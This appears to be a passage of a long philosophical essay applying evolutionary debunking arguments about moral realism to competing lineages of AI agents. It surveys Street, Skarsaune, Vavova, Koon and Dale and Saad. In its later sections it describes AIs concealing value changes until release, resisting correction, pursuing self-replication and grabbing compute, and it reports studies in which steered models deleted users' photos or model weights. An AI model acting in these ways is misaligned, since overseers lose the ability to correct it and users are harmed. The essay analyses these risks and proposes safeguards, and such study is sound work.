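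A realist who rejects the definition has to allow that a whole species could enjoy pain. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. He has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it seems odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it when he likes it. Natural selection also easily explains why nearly everyone thinks such sensations are bad, so the realist would face the original dilemma again over that belief.

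A realist who accepts the definition avoids these problems, but then pain is bad only because the sufferer unreflectively takes it to be bad. Street counts this reaction as an evaluative attitude. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all such attitudes, so she concludes that the badness of pain is not one of these truths. She thinks a similar argument works for pleasure.

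Skarsaune replies that the dilemma treats four kinds of mental state as if they were one:

- disliking a sensation or feeling distress at it;
- feeling a push to avoid or stop it;
- believing that one has a reason to stop it;
- believing that it is bad.

Being in pain can't require beliefs about reasons or badness, because animals without concepts feel pain. It plausibly requires dislike, but realists never said that value is independent of what people like and dislike. Parfit and the philosopher Thomas Nagel were both realists about the badness of pain, yet Parfit wrote that our likings and dislikings make sensations pleasant or painful, and Nagel described pain as something we feel an involuntary aversion to. Skarsaune takes realism to mean that truths about value don't depend on our beliefs or judgements. On this view, someone in pain who judges that the pain isn't bad is usually mistaken.

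This reply is convincing if realism is about what is true regardless of what anyone thinks, since disliking a headache isn't a thought about its value. Street said she was defining realism for her own purposes, but if her definition excludes Parfit and Nagel, the pain dilemma is no objection to the best-known realists about pain.

Distinguishing the four states matters even more for AI agents. The states usually occur together in people, but an AI agent might try to stop a process, and believe that the process is bad, without feeling distress. If pain requires distress, such an agent is not in pain.

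### Would AI agents value things because they enjoy them?

Skarsaune wrote only about people. If P is true, his argument extends to AI agents only if they feel pleasure and come to value things because of it. He suggests that selection used pleasure to motivate people because human traits evolved from older animal traits, and because a tendency to enjoy something is an efficient way for genes to encode that it helps survival. AI agents did not evolve from animals, and a firm that copies an agent's weights copies its judgements directly, whether or not the agent has ever enjoyed anything.

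Training doesn't require pleasure either. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses a language model that was trained with rewards to find its way through a maze. The reward was a number outside the model, which the training program used to adjust the model's weights. The model didn't have to represent the reward, let alone enjoy it. A Reciprocity agent could likewise value returning help because training rewarded it for doing so and firms then copied it, with no pleasure at any stage.

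Even if agents feel pleasure, it matters whether the pleasure or the value came first. Suppose a Reciprocity agent feels pleased after returning a favour because it has done what it thinks it should. Its value then explains its pleasure. P still implies that returning favours is usually good for this agent, but it would imply the same about any value that an agent enjoyed acting on. A Replication agent that felt pleased by each new copy would also be right that copying was good for it.

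The pleasure does not support what either agent believes. The Reciprocity agent thinks it should return help even when it doesn't enjoy doing so. The Replication agent thinks its copies are good in themselves, but if they are good only because they please it, a developer could give it the same benefit by making it enjoy something else.

### Evidence of pleasant and unpleasant states

Whether AI systems can feel pleasure depends partly on what pleasure is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents (AI agents built on language models) probably have no pleasure if pleasure depends on how an experience feels, but may have some if pleasure is a favourable attitude to something.

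Many researchers study the narrower question of whether language models have states, conscious or not, that affect thought and behaviour as pleasure and pain do. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pattern of internal activity related to pain in all 25 open-weight models they examined. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they artificially strengthened it in models from the Qwen 2.5 family, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally.

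The models did this even when they got nothing for pressing the button. An animal in pain looks for relief, but Tagliabue and colleagues think their results reflect a breakdown in the models' usual avoidance of harm more than an attempt to escape.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested something closer to Skarsaune's mechanism. They had models write about two meaningless "zones" and added a pattern linked to good or bad feelings while the model processed the passages about one zone. Then they removed the pattern and asked the model to choose a zone. Models tended to prefer a zone paired with the good pattern and avoid one paired with the bad pattern. The effect was clear in five of the seven models even when the text was identical in every condition, so those models weren't just reacting to cheerful or gloomy words.

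The models' apparently learned preference for places that felt good was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit, and the effect was equal on their predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models treat the good or bad state as a property of the zone, available to anyone who chooses it, rather than as a record of how they felt there. This differs from Skarsaune's mechanism, which requires the agent's own enjoyment.

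Williams reviews three other studies and argues that their results could come from preferences, beliefs about value or role-play instead of anything like pleasure. For example, a chess player can keep track of how well a game is going without feeling much about it. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. These patterns may not show that Claude feels anything, since a person can know that a friend is sad without being sad.

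Williams therefore calls the question "wide open". *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) holds that evidence for welfare-like states is growing quickly and that such states would affect behaviour whatever we conclude about moral status. These views are compatible, and neither implies that today's models feel anything. For now, we don't know whether Skarsaune's account could apply to any AI agent's own pleasures.

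### Values that do not depend on pleasure

The other half of the argument is that if P is false, many or most of our beliefs about value are false anyway. This is plausible for people because so many of their beliefs about value concern pleasure and pain, but it may not be true of AI agents. A Reciprocity agent that negotiates contracts might have 1,000 beliefs about value, nearly all of them about debts, promises and fair shares. If only 50 depend on P, the other 950 could be true even if P is false.

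A realist who denies any link between selection and moral truth has to treat those 950 beliefs as probably false, or at least unjustified. The falsehood of P doesn't imply this, so the debunking argument would give the realist a new problem. If P is true, the agent is no better off, because selection didn't lead it to these beliefs through pleasure. Skarsaune's argument therefore covers only some agents:

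| | Agents that value things because they enjoy them | Agents whose values have nothing to do with pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | Selection tends to make what they value good for them | P gives no link between selection and the truth of their values |
| P is false | Many or most of their values are mistaken anyway | Many of their values could be correct, but P gives no reason to think so |

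Replication and Reciprocity agents that feel nothing both belong in the right-hand column, though a good argument for returning help could still justify the Reciprocity agent's belief.

Welfare agents don't fit neatly into either category. Even if they feel nothing, many of their beliefs are about the pleasure and pain of others, so those beliefs are mostly false if P is false. If P is true, pain is usually bad for hens, as Welfare agents believe. The agents may have learned this from human writing, and on Skarsaune's account, people came to believe that pain is bad through a process that also made them right. The agents would then be like a doctor who has never had a migraine but has learned from patients how bad migraines are. So the argument could support Welfare agents' beliefs even if the agents have no pleasures of their own.

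They can learn this way that pain is bad for the hen. They also believe they ought to do something about it, but P doesn't imply that they ought to.

### From one's own pleasure to everyone's

Suppose that a Welfare agent does feel pleasure, and that it can spare a hen 10 units of pain by giving up 2 units of its own pleasure. P implies that the hen has a strong reason to escape the pain, but she can't open her cage. P also implies that the agent has some reason to keep its 2 units, but it doesn't imply that the agent has any reason to help the hen. That would require her pain to be bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it, a stronger claim that Skarsaune explicitly distinguishes from P.

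An agent might enjoy helping hens, just as our ancestors enjoyed seeing their children do well. Helping would then be good for the agent and give it a reason to help, but the agent would lose this reason if it stopped enjoying the work. Competition also makes such enjoyment unlikely to spread unless customers reward it.

Universal benevolence would supply the missing step, since it implies that the hen's 10 units outweigh the agent's 2. But Kahane objects that it is no guide if our beliefs about what is good for anyone have lost their justification. He compares people in this situation to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire the leader only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop believing the leader is great, rather than go back to arguing about why.

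Skarsaune's argument could help here, since it explains how selection could have led people to correct beliefs about pain if P is true. Together, P and universal benevolence support much of what Welfare agents believe. But P fits egoism just as well, since an egoist also thinks that each person's pleasure is good for that person. Singer and de Lazari-Radek doubt Crisp's view that egoism resists debunking as well as benevolence does, because they aren't convinced that the two are equally far from what evolution would favour. P can't settle this dispute, so the case for Welfare still depends on an independent argument for impartiality.

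### Other ways to defend the belief that pain is bad

Jaquet's *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018) describes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own later answer to Kahane. They say that selection did not have to produce the belief that pain is bad, because the feeling of pain is enough to make people avoid it. Jaquet replies that the belief could still be a by-product of the dislike of pain that selection favoured, in which case its origin would be just as unrelated to its truth as if selection had favoured the belief itself.

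Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, questions whether selection explains even our dislike of pain. Bramble suggests that animals may have hated pain from the start, because it really is bad for them, and that selection then favoured those whose injuries happened to hurt. The usual account is that injuries hurt, and that animals which hated the feeling avoided injury and left more offspring.

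A debunker could say instead that our hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together. Bramble finds this implausible, because any other feeling would then have worked as well as pain, yet pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way other feelings don't. This is weak evidence, since a creature that evolved to hate a feeling would probably also think the feeling deserved to be hated.

The little evidence from language models doesn't fit Bramble's order of events. Berg and Kaiser found that good and bad patterns had almost no effect on the choices of a model that had learned only to predict text. The effect appeared mainly after developers trained the model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. If AI systems ever come to hate some of their own states, training may be the cause. But these results don't count against Bramble's account of animals, because nobody knows whether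 the patterns feel like anything.

Jaquet offers utilitarians a compromise. The principle of universal benevolence would be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, but what is good for a particular person would depend on that person's own attitudes. On this view, pain is bad for people because they dislike it, and it would have been good for them if selection had made them want it. This explains why selection led people to correct beliefs about their own good, but it requires giving up realism about well-being.

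Jaquet allows two versions of this view. On one, what is good for someone is pleasure, understood as a favourable attitude. On the other, it is getting what one wants. The second version would have awkward results for Welfare agents. A Replication agent wants more copies of itself, so each new copy would be good for that agent even if the agent felt nothing. A Welfare agent would then have to weigh the wants of every Replication agent against the suffering of hens, and each new copy would add another set of wants to consider.

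## May the defence assume the values it sets out to justify?

Third-factor replies start from a claim about value. Enoch assumes that survival is good, Brosnan that well-being is good, and Skarsaune, in one of his two cases, that pleasure is good. Selection probably influenced people's belief in all these claims. If a debunking argument puts every moral belief in doubt, it is unclear whether anyone may rely on some of those beliefs to defend the rest.

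### The charge of begging the question

Street raised this objection in a 2008 reply to Copp, who links moral truth to the codes that societies need. *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (Berker 2014) quotes her complaint that defences like his are "trivially question-begging". If someone assumes certain views about how to live and then observes that selection pushed people towards them, they have only restated the match between selection and moral truth, and doing so, in Street's words, "does nothing to explain the coincidence".

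A passage in *moral lottery* (2011) compares the realist to someone whose only reason for thinking she has won a lottery is that she entered it. Realists believe that other causes might have led people to accept any of countless coherent but false systems of values. When asked why their own system is one of the true ones, they can only repeat that it is.

A realist can answer that perception is in the same position, since nobody can check their senses without using them. Street replies by comparing two defences of eyesight. In one, a woman looks around and judges that there are six chairs, a laptop and a table. She notes that evolution gave her the ability to make this judgement, and concludes that the ability is reliable. In the other, she reasons that nearby objects can injure, feed or eat an animal, so animals that detected them accurately left more descendants, and she is one of those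 descendants. Both defences rely on the senses, but Street thinks that only the second gives the woman a good reason to trust them, and that third-factor replies are like the first.

This isn't entirely fair to Enoch, who explains why many different beliefs, such as those about injuries or children, should be roughly right if survival is good. But the second defence of eyesight also explains why mistakes were harmful, since an animal that misjudged the edge of a cliff fell. By contrast, people who valued survival would have left just as many descendants even if survival were not good.

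Berker thinks the charge raises an old problem that is among the hardest in philosophy: how to justify our most basic faculties without relying on them. Berker also thinks that evolution adds little to this problem and that rejecting realism doesn't solve it. Street's antirealism depends on a claim about what makes it true that someone has a reason, and her belief in that claim must have causes too. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that nobody knows enough about where such theoretical beliefs come from to build a debunking argument against them.

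### A dilemma for the debunker

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that the debunker loses whether or not the defence may make moral assumptions. She compares the debunker to an optometrist who warns a patient that his colour vision may be faulty. The patient can't settle the matter by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue. But the optometrist has evidence of a fault, and Vavova asks what evidence the debunker has.

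It isn't enough that selection favours fitness rather than truth, because it did so in the case of eyesight too. The debunker also needs a premise that Vavova calls Gap, which is that the true moral beliefs and the adaptive ones come apart. Most people accept this. Having as many babies as possible might increase a person's fitness, but few people think it is a duty. The dilemma is about how anyone could know that Gap is true:

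- If moral assumptions are allowed, people can say where true and adaptive beliefs differ. They can also say where they coincide, as in the belief that pain is bad, and use those beliefs to correct the others.
- If no moral assumptions are allowed, morality could be about anything, even throwing oneself off cliffs. Nobody can then say whether adaptive beliefs tend to be true or false, so there is no evidence that people are mistaken.

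It would be arbitrary for a debunker to allow only the moral assumptions needed to establish Gap, letting people assume that they have no duty to maximise their offspring but not that pain is bad.

Without moral assumptions, people also have no reason to think their moral beliefs are true. Vavova accepts this but thinks it is a different objection, one that treats beliefs as unjustified until they are proven. Debunkers instead claim to have biological evidence that moral beliefs in particular are likely to be mistaken.

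Debunkers might say that selection is effectively random with respect to moral truth. Vavova imagines someone trying to find out who the 19th US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. The chance of drawing the right name is about 2%, but we know that only because we know the draw has no connection with who was president. Debunkers who call selection random need an argument that it likewise has no connection with moral truth, and Vavova thinks any such argument will require moral assumptions.

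### Judging reliability on independent evidence

Koon defends the debunker by appealing to calibrationism, the view that people should adjust their beliefs to evidence about their own reliability. Calibrationism is the source of what philosophers call the independence requirement, the rule that a faculty in doubt can't be evidence of its own reliability. In Koon's example, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee. Half of those who take the drug have vivid hallucinations of geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He can't argue that he is actually seeing geese and therefore isn't hallucinating.

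Suppose 1,000 people in Alex's position drive past the field, and real geese are there for ten of them. About half of the other 990, or 495, hallucinate geese. Of the 505 people who see geese, only ten are right, which is about 2%. Alex can work this out from what he knows about the drug and the field, without first deciding whether to trust his eyes. Nobody has comparable figures for how often moral intuitions are right.

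The independence requirement rules out third-factor replies. According to Koon, people who set their moral intuitions aside have no more reason to connect goodness with survival and well-being than with death and misery. A Transarcturian could argue that staying out of the forbidden zones is good, that selection taught her people to stay out, and that their sense of what is forbidden is therefore reliable. Few human readers would accept this argument. Koon finds it hard to see any reason, apart from chauvinism, to accept the same kind of argument from people.

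A realist might say that human morality, unlike the Transarcturians' rule about a forest, is about things that obviously matter, such as pain and friendship. But a Transarcturian would think it equally obvious that the forest matters.

Koon also denies that the debunker needs to know anything about morality to show that people are unreliable about it, just as Pete didn't need to know what his defective metronome was supposed to detect. The same is true of beliefs chosen by roulette. Suppose a fair wheel has ten pockets, each standing for a different answer to the same question, and no two answers can both be true. At least nine are wrong, so a spin picks the right answer at most 10% of the time, whatever the question is about. Koon thinks moral evolution was similar, because small changes in our ancestors' genes or surroundings could have given people very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees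 and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are far more violent. One explanation is that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos lived on the other side of the Congo River, where there were no gorillas.

This is a good answer to Vavova's example of the hat, but how much it proves depends on which moral codes are on the wheel. If every conceivable code is on it, nearly all of them must be mostly wrong. If it has only codes that social animals could live by, they may agree on a great deal, and logic alone no longer guarantees that they are mostly wrong. Hopster (2019) similarly argues that Street's challenge depends on which other judgements people could have endorsed, and that it may succeed only against some forms of realism.

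Koon admits that a few attitudes, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and feeling affection for one's children, would have evolved in almost any conditions. These are among the attitudes that Enoch and Skarsaune rely on most. The comparison with roulette doesn't count against them, so Koon has to argue that selection favoured them for some reason other than their truth.

Developers could restart a population of AI agents from its first round 100 times, with small random changes, and record which value became most common each time. If Reciprocity did so in 95 runs, its success would not be a matter of chance, though it might still have succeeded whether or not it was true. If ten incompatible values each became most common in about ten runs, an agent that held one of them would have the reason for doubt that Koon describes.

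The independence requirement is controversial. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that people should weigh all their evidence, including both the evidence that puts a faculty in doubt and the judgements the faculty produces. On this view, some very obvious moral beliefs might survive. Koon has no decisive argument against Kelly, but points out that even on this view, evidence that a faculty is unreliable often defeats a belief it produces.

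### Which moral assumptions are permissible?

Sinclair distinguishes formal assumptions about morality from substantive ones. One formal assumption is that moral truths, if there are any, don't depend on what people think, while "cruelty is wrong" is a substantive one. With some subjects, only formal assumptions seem permissible. For example, if a friend claims to communicate with ghosts, we can let him assume that ghosts are not physical, but not that his aunt's ghost lives in the attic.

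To explain how we know about physical objects such as boulders, we need more than formal assumptions. We have to assume that we have bodies and sense organs, and live in a world that is roughly as it looks. We can then learn how eyes work and when they mislead us, which may lead us to give up some of the beliefs we started with. Sinclair thinks we can do the same in ethics. We might start from the rough idea that goodness has something to do with fundamental human needs, study how people come to call things good, and revise the idea as we learn more.

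He places the burden of proof on the debunker, who has to show that substantive moral assumptions are illegitimate. Saying that they come from a contaminated source would beg the question, since the debunking argument is supposed to establish that. A debunker could point out that people disagree about ethics, but then the argument would depend on moral disagreement rather than evolution.

Sinclair is right that debunkers can't simply ban moral assumptions. But it remains unclear whether morality is more like boulders or more like ghosts. People who are wrong about where a boulder is eventually find out by walking into it. Sinclair replies that demanding this kind of test for moral beliefs would also beg the question, because it would treat ethics as a science. That may be true, but without any such test, people who start from different assumptions might revise them carefully for centuries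 and never agree.

### Does the debunking argument defeat itself?

Koon's argument relies on a principle about when beliefs are justified, but evolution may also have shaped people's sense of what justifies a belief. If an evolutionary history undermines moral beliefs, it seems to undermine this principle too, which would leave the debunker without an argument. Vavova, Berker, and Levy and Levy have raised versions of this objection.

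Koon replies that little is known about how people's standards of justification evolved, but doesn't want to depend on this reply, because the objection could become stronger as scientists learn more. For example, these standards might turn out to have evolved to help people agree with the rest of their tribe.

The main reply to the self-defeat objection is a thought experiment. Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, an imaginary drug that distorts all reasoning about what one ought to do or believe, without the user noticing. He decides to give up his new moral opinions. If the objection were sound, he should keep them, because the drug also casts doubt on the principle that led him to give them up. Koon thinks it is plainly wrong that he should keep them. Someone who can trust neither his moral opinions nor his standards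 of justification should suspend judgement about both.

This shows that the objection can't restore anyone's confidence in their moral beliefs. But Koon accepts that it also means Eric can't be confident that he ought to suspend judgement. A debunker who is a realist about standards of justification would face the same difficulty. Street avoids it because she thinks these standards, like values, depend on people's attitudes.

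The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose standards of evidence may be poor, perhaps because customers kept choosing agents that told them what they wanted to hear. If a Replication agent learned this about itself, it couldn't dismiss the debunking argument by saying that it judges arguments badly. It would have reason to doubt its standards of evidence as well as its values.

### The test of symmetry

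The philosophers in this debate discuss how people may defend their values. A Replication agent could defend its own values in much the same way:

- More copies of us are good.
- Selection favours agents that make more copies of themselves, and it led us to value copying.
- Selection therefore led us towards something good, so our beliefs about value are reliable.

If we replace "more copies" with "survival" in the Replication agent's argument, the result is very close to Enoch's. The agent's claim about selection is even more secure than Enoch's, because selection always favours copying but favours survival only when it leads to more copies. The agent's reasoning is also no more obviously circular. Enoch uses the goodness of survival to support many other beliefs, and the agent can use the goodness of having more copies to support the belief that it should earn money for computing power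 or keep a backup in a second data centre.

If agents may make moral assumptions, Vavova's dilemma protects Replication better than the other two values. Replication agents who think only the number of their copies matters would hold that the true beliefs about value are the ones that lead to more copies. They would therefore reject Gap, and a debunker couldn't convince them that selection led them astray. Reciprocity agents accept Gap to some extent, since they think they should return help even when it doesn't benefit them. Welfare agents accept it more fully, since they think that what is right differs greatly from what gets them copied. So Replication agents would have the least reason to doubt their value, even though selection did the most to produce it.

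Vavova could accept this result, because she claims only that people have no evidence of error, and says that this doesn't show their beliefs are true. But if a Replication agent can use the same defence, the defence can't make Reciprocity or Welfare more credible than Replication.

Suppose 20 Replication lineages each believe that their own copies are better than all others. At most one lineage can be right. Yet all 20 can give the argument above and conclude that their beliefs are reliable, so at least 19 reach a false conclusion about which copies are best. An agent that knows this should not become more confident in its value just because it can give the argument.

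Reciprocity and Welfare agents therefore need some other reason to accept their starting assumptions. Seeming obvious isn't enough, since the goodness of copies may seem just as obvious to a Replication agent. An argument would be better, such as the reasoned Reciprocity lineage's objection to unjustified exemptions. Welfare agents can say that they claim no exemption, because they count everyone's well-being equally. A Replication agent does seem to claim one, so it ought to be able to say why its copies are good in themselves when equally capable agents from another lineage are not.

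The Replication agent could answer that its copies are better and that this needs no explanation. If it has learned from human writing to distrust such answers when others give them, its own beliefs conflict, and it may have to give up Replication to resolve the conflict. If it has never cared about unexplained exemptions, it faces no such conflict, and Reciprocity and Welfare are better supported only for those who already think that exemptions require a justification.

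Realists can defend Reciprocity and Welfare this way if moral assumptions are permissible. Agents can rely on whatever reasons they have for these values, and a third-factor reply may help explain how selection could have led them to something true, though it adds little to those reasons. If the independence requirement rules out all moral assumptions, third-factor replies fail for all three lineages.

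### Can people judge between the lineages?

People could find some faults in a Replication agent's argument without making any moral assumptions. They could point out a contradiction, show that a factual claim is false, such as the claim that all the agent's copies enjoy their existence, or show that the argument works equally well for 19 other lineages. But a consistent and well-informed Replication agent might still think its copies are better than everyone else's, and people would then need moral beliefs of their own to say it was wrong.

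Human moral beliefs are at least partly independent of the agents' history. Natural selection shaped those beliefs long before any AI agents existed, so competition among agents can't have distorted them. But Koon doubts the human moral sense too. If Koon and the moral realists are both right, people can't justifiably say that any of the three values is better than the others.

Sinclair holds that people can start from some of their moral beliefs and correct them as they go. If so, they should allow for ways their history may have biased them. Natural selection more easily explains why people value returning help than why they care about hens, so human approval of Reciprocity is weaker evidence than human approval of Welfare. But it is unclear how much people approve of Welfare, since many who say they care about hens still buy the cheapest eggs.

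People would have a motive to reject Replication even if the copies were good, because each new copy uses electricity and computing power that people might want for themselves. So although selection never gave people any feelings about copies of AI agents, they may not be neutral judges of Replication in the way they are of the forbidden zones.

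## What follows for AI agents, and for people planning ahead, if the values are debunked?

If a debunking argument succeeds against AI agents, they are no longer justified in holding their values. This doesn't settle whether those values are correct or whether a future shaped by them would be good. Suppose Welfare has become the most common value because customers liked considerate assistants, and no agent can give an independent reason for it. The agents still treat sick animals and keep people fed. If well-being is good, this future is going well, just as a patient can recover when the doctor chose the right drug on a hunch.

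An agent's effect on the world also depends on more than whether its values are correct. Welfare agents with the correct value would make the world worse if they wrongly thought that hens enjoyed living in cages. Replication agents might do some good by accident if their copies enjoyed existing and left enough room for everyone else. AIs could also treat people well even if moral realism is false. Sekatskaya suggests that AIs may get a "digital moral sense" from human writing and training. If that sense includes a firm concern for humanity, it could keep AIs friendly even if they can't justify the concern.

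People have to rely on their own moral beliefs to call any of these futures good, and a global debunking argument would undermine those beliefs too, though it would not make the hens in the Welfare future any worse off.

### Constructivism as a way out

Street avoids her own dilemma by making moral truth depend on the attitudes that evolution helped produce. She thinks nothing was valuable until there were creatures that valued things.

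*Applications in Metaethics* explains how this works in her version of constructivism, on which a person's reasons depend on which of her value judgements withstand scrutiny in light of the rest. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to board a plane if that is the only way to get there, even if she doesn't know it. When judgements conflict, what she should do depends on which is stronger and more central to what she values. Suppose Beth thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and also thinks she should live a long, healthy life, but doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If the second judgement is the deeper one in this sense, she should leave the chili.

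Street was writing about people, but if her view also holds for AI agents, the history of their values matters much less. If a copying error caused a Reciprocity agent to value returning help, it really should return help, provided that the value fits with the rest of what it cares about. If it cares more deeply about the households in its town than about the rival egg shop, it should cut its prices. A Welfare agent has a reason to help a hen that will never repay it.

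Street's view allows that a Replication agent that consistently cares only about its copies has a reason to make more of them. In later work she accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Twenty Replication lineages could likewise all be right that they have reason to promote their own copies. They would be wrong only if they thought everyone else had reason to promote those copies too.

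None of this gives people a reason to welcome a future full of Replication agents. On the same view, people's reasons depend on what people value. Someone who cares about what happens to humans and hens after her death has a reason to prevent that future, although its inhabitants would have reasons to bring it about. The agents' approval doesn't change this, because if it did, developers could make any future good by filling it with agents that approved of it.

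It is also unclear whether constructivism escapes debunking. If Ann judges that Bob must get to Rome, then according to her judgements he has a reason to board a plane, but it doesn't follow that he actually has one. *Applications in Metaethics* infers that logic alone also can't show why Ann's judgements settle what she herself has reason to do. That step needs an intuition about reasons, which evolution may have shaped. Street anticipates this kind of worry and replies that an alien with completely different values could reach the same theory from the same considerations, so the theory doesn't depend on human values. The alien would still need to share human standards of evidence, and she admits that this complicates her reply.

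Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that origins can matter even if constructivism is true. Suppose a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after learning how it evolved and reflecting on it. On a constructivist view, her belief is then mistaken, and evidence about how it evolved is evidence against it. A Reciprocity agent that cared about not having accidental beliefs could give up its value in the same way.

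### Which values should people give AI?

The philosophers Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments bear on both parts of the alignment problem, the problem of making sure that highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values. The technical part is how to get an AI to act on the values its developers intend, and the other part is which values those should be. Dale and Saad have in mind arguments against the evolved values of humans, not against values that spread among AIs by copying.

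Developers could aim at several kinds of values, and a debunking argument could affect each:

| What developers aim at | How a debunking argument could matter |
|---|---|
| What people prefer | People may want an AI to take account of where their values came from |
| The result of a procedure, such as a vote | The argument may show that the rules about who can vote rest on a bias |
| A stated moral principle, such as benefiting all sentient beings | The argument may lower confidence in the principle or in its rivals |
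| Whatever the true moral theory recommends | Choosing this aim is a moral judgement too, so a global argument applies to it |

For example, people might refuse to count the preferences of digital minds. Dale and Saad think the debunking argument may well debunk this exclusion if the bias behind it exists only because of which partners people's ancestors could cooperate with.

An unsound debunking argument can still matter. Dale and Saad describe an engineer whose values are correct but who has misleading evidence that evolution has made everyone's values hopelessly wrong. It seems wrong for her to build those values into an AI as if she had never seen the evidence. They also think the most sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than rebuilding most of one's beliefs.

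The right response for a less confident developer depends on how she handles moral uncertainty. Suppose she is 70% confident that only people matter and 30% confident that hens matter too, and an argument that traces indifference to animals to tribal instincts changes this to 55% and 45%. She will build the same AI as before if she follows the theory she finds most likely. But if she weighs each theory by its probability and by how much is at stake, she will give concern for hens 50% more weight. Dale and Saad note that this second method has its own problem, because nobody knows how to compare stakes across moral theories.

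### When an AI accepts the argument

An AI may also come across debunking arguments by itself and change its values if it finds one convincing. Hiding the arguments probably won't work, because their premises are scattered across the training data and capable systems will have access to the internet. An AI might even notice that the arguments are missing and infer that its developers hid them because they were good.

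If an AI first meets these arguments after its release, values that looked safe in training may then change. The AI might also hide the change. Dale and Saad compare an AI that holds back its doubts until its release to a child in a strict religious home who puts off thinking about her doubts until she is somewhere she can think freely.

Teaching an AI to accept only the good arguments has risks too. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it came from tribal instincts might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also look for arguments against whichever of its values are hardest to satisfy, which Dale and Saad call value tampering. For example, a Welfare agent that found hens hard to help would have a motive to look for arguments against caring about them.

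They come closest to the case of the three lineages when they discuss the origins of an AI's own values. An AI that has learned to care where values come from, they remark, will notice that humans chose its values and that humans often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth. The same point applies directly to differential copying, and an agent that could read the logs of its own lineage might find the argument more convincing than people do.

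*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly warns that an AI able to evaluate its own values may be much harder to align and control. It also mentions the more hopeful idea that advanced AIs might learn moral facts by reasoning, if some form of moral realism is correct. Developers would then need to judge whether a change in an AI's values had improved or corrupted them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) observes that guarding against harmful changes in values requires some view about which values are better. It proposes general tests instead of a fixed list of correct values, such as whether a change makes the values more coherent or more consistent with the facts. These tests would catch a Welfare agent that stopped helping hens because of a false claim about their brains, but they might miss one that became a perfectly coherent Replication agent.

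Asking an agent about its values may not reveal whether they have changed. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models that repeatedly revised themselves kept stating certain values very consistently, but their behaviour may not have been as stable. The values a model names can also be a poor guide to what it does. In nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never named safety as one of its values, although it treated safety as a rule for how to operate.

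### Why it may be safer to revise too little

Dale and Saad conclude that AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. Responding badly to such an argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe, since much else could be wrong with it. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can overcome many mistakes as long as she doesn't adopt a goal that destroys her future.

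This is a good argument for an AI that starts out safe and whose overseers can correct it later, but it is much weaker for agents whose values spread by competition. Nobody chose Replication because it was safe, and if its agents are already taking computing power from everyone else, a debunking argument that made them hesitate would be welcome. Even for Welfare, caution can preserve mistakes. If the agents care about hens but wrongly ignore fish, the fish will keep suffering for as long as the agents remain cautious.

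Dale and Saad therefore want AIs that resist such changes by default but let people correct them. They doubt that current training methods alone can produce good judgement about debunking arguments. Experts disagree about these arguments, so developers have no agreed right answers to train on. Teaching an AI to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action would probably be better. But an AI may resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. If developers punish the resistance they notice, the AI may learn to hide it.

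### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks instead of to any single AI. The members vote, and the group acts only if a large majority or all of them agree. An argument that corrupts one member will probably not convince the rest, so a bad argument should usually result in inaction, which people can put right later. Humans could also keep a veto.

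One simple proposed test uses three copies of the language model GPT-4. Developers would train one to think like a utilitarian, one like a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and one like a defender of common-sense morality. The three would receive made-up evidence that humans think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. They would then vote as a parliament on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person did not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

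Dale and Saad present this as an idea to test, and they report no results. Saad's website lists the paper as a working paper, and no published version or reply seems to have appeared.

Later studies of language models suggest where the parliament might fail, though none tested the parliament itself. The proposal leaves open whether members should debate before they vote, since debate could lead to groupthink. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that came to agree about who was to blame also cited more similar values. Some that changed their verdicts adopted values that only their opponents had cited at first. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with groups of two or three that discussed them. The groups were more willing to accept breaking a moral duty for the sake of overall welfare.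 In the test with the budget, discussion might therefore change the deontologist's vote, which is the one most likely to save the person.

Secret, separate votes would avoid that problem, but they help only if the members make different mistakes. If three members each have an independent 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, all three will fall for it 0.1% of the time. If half of each member's risk comes from a shared weakness, the figure rises to about 5%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Three copies of GPT-4 with different instructions may be less diverse than their instructions suggest.

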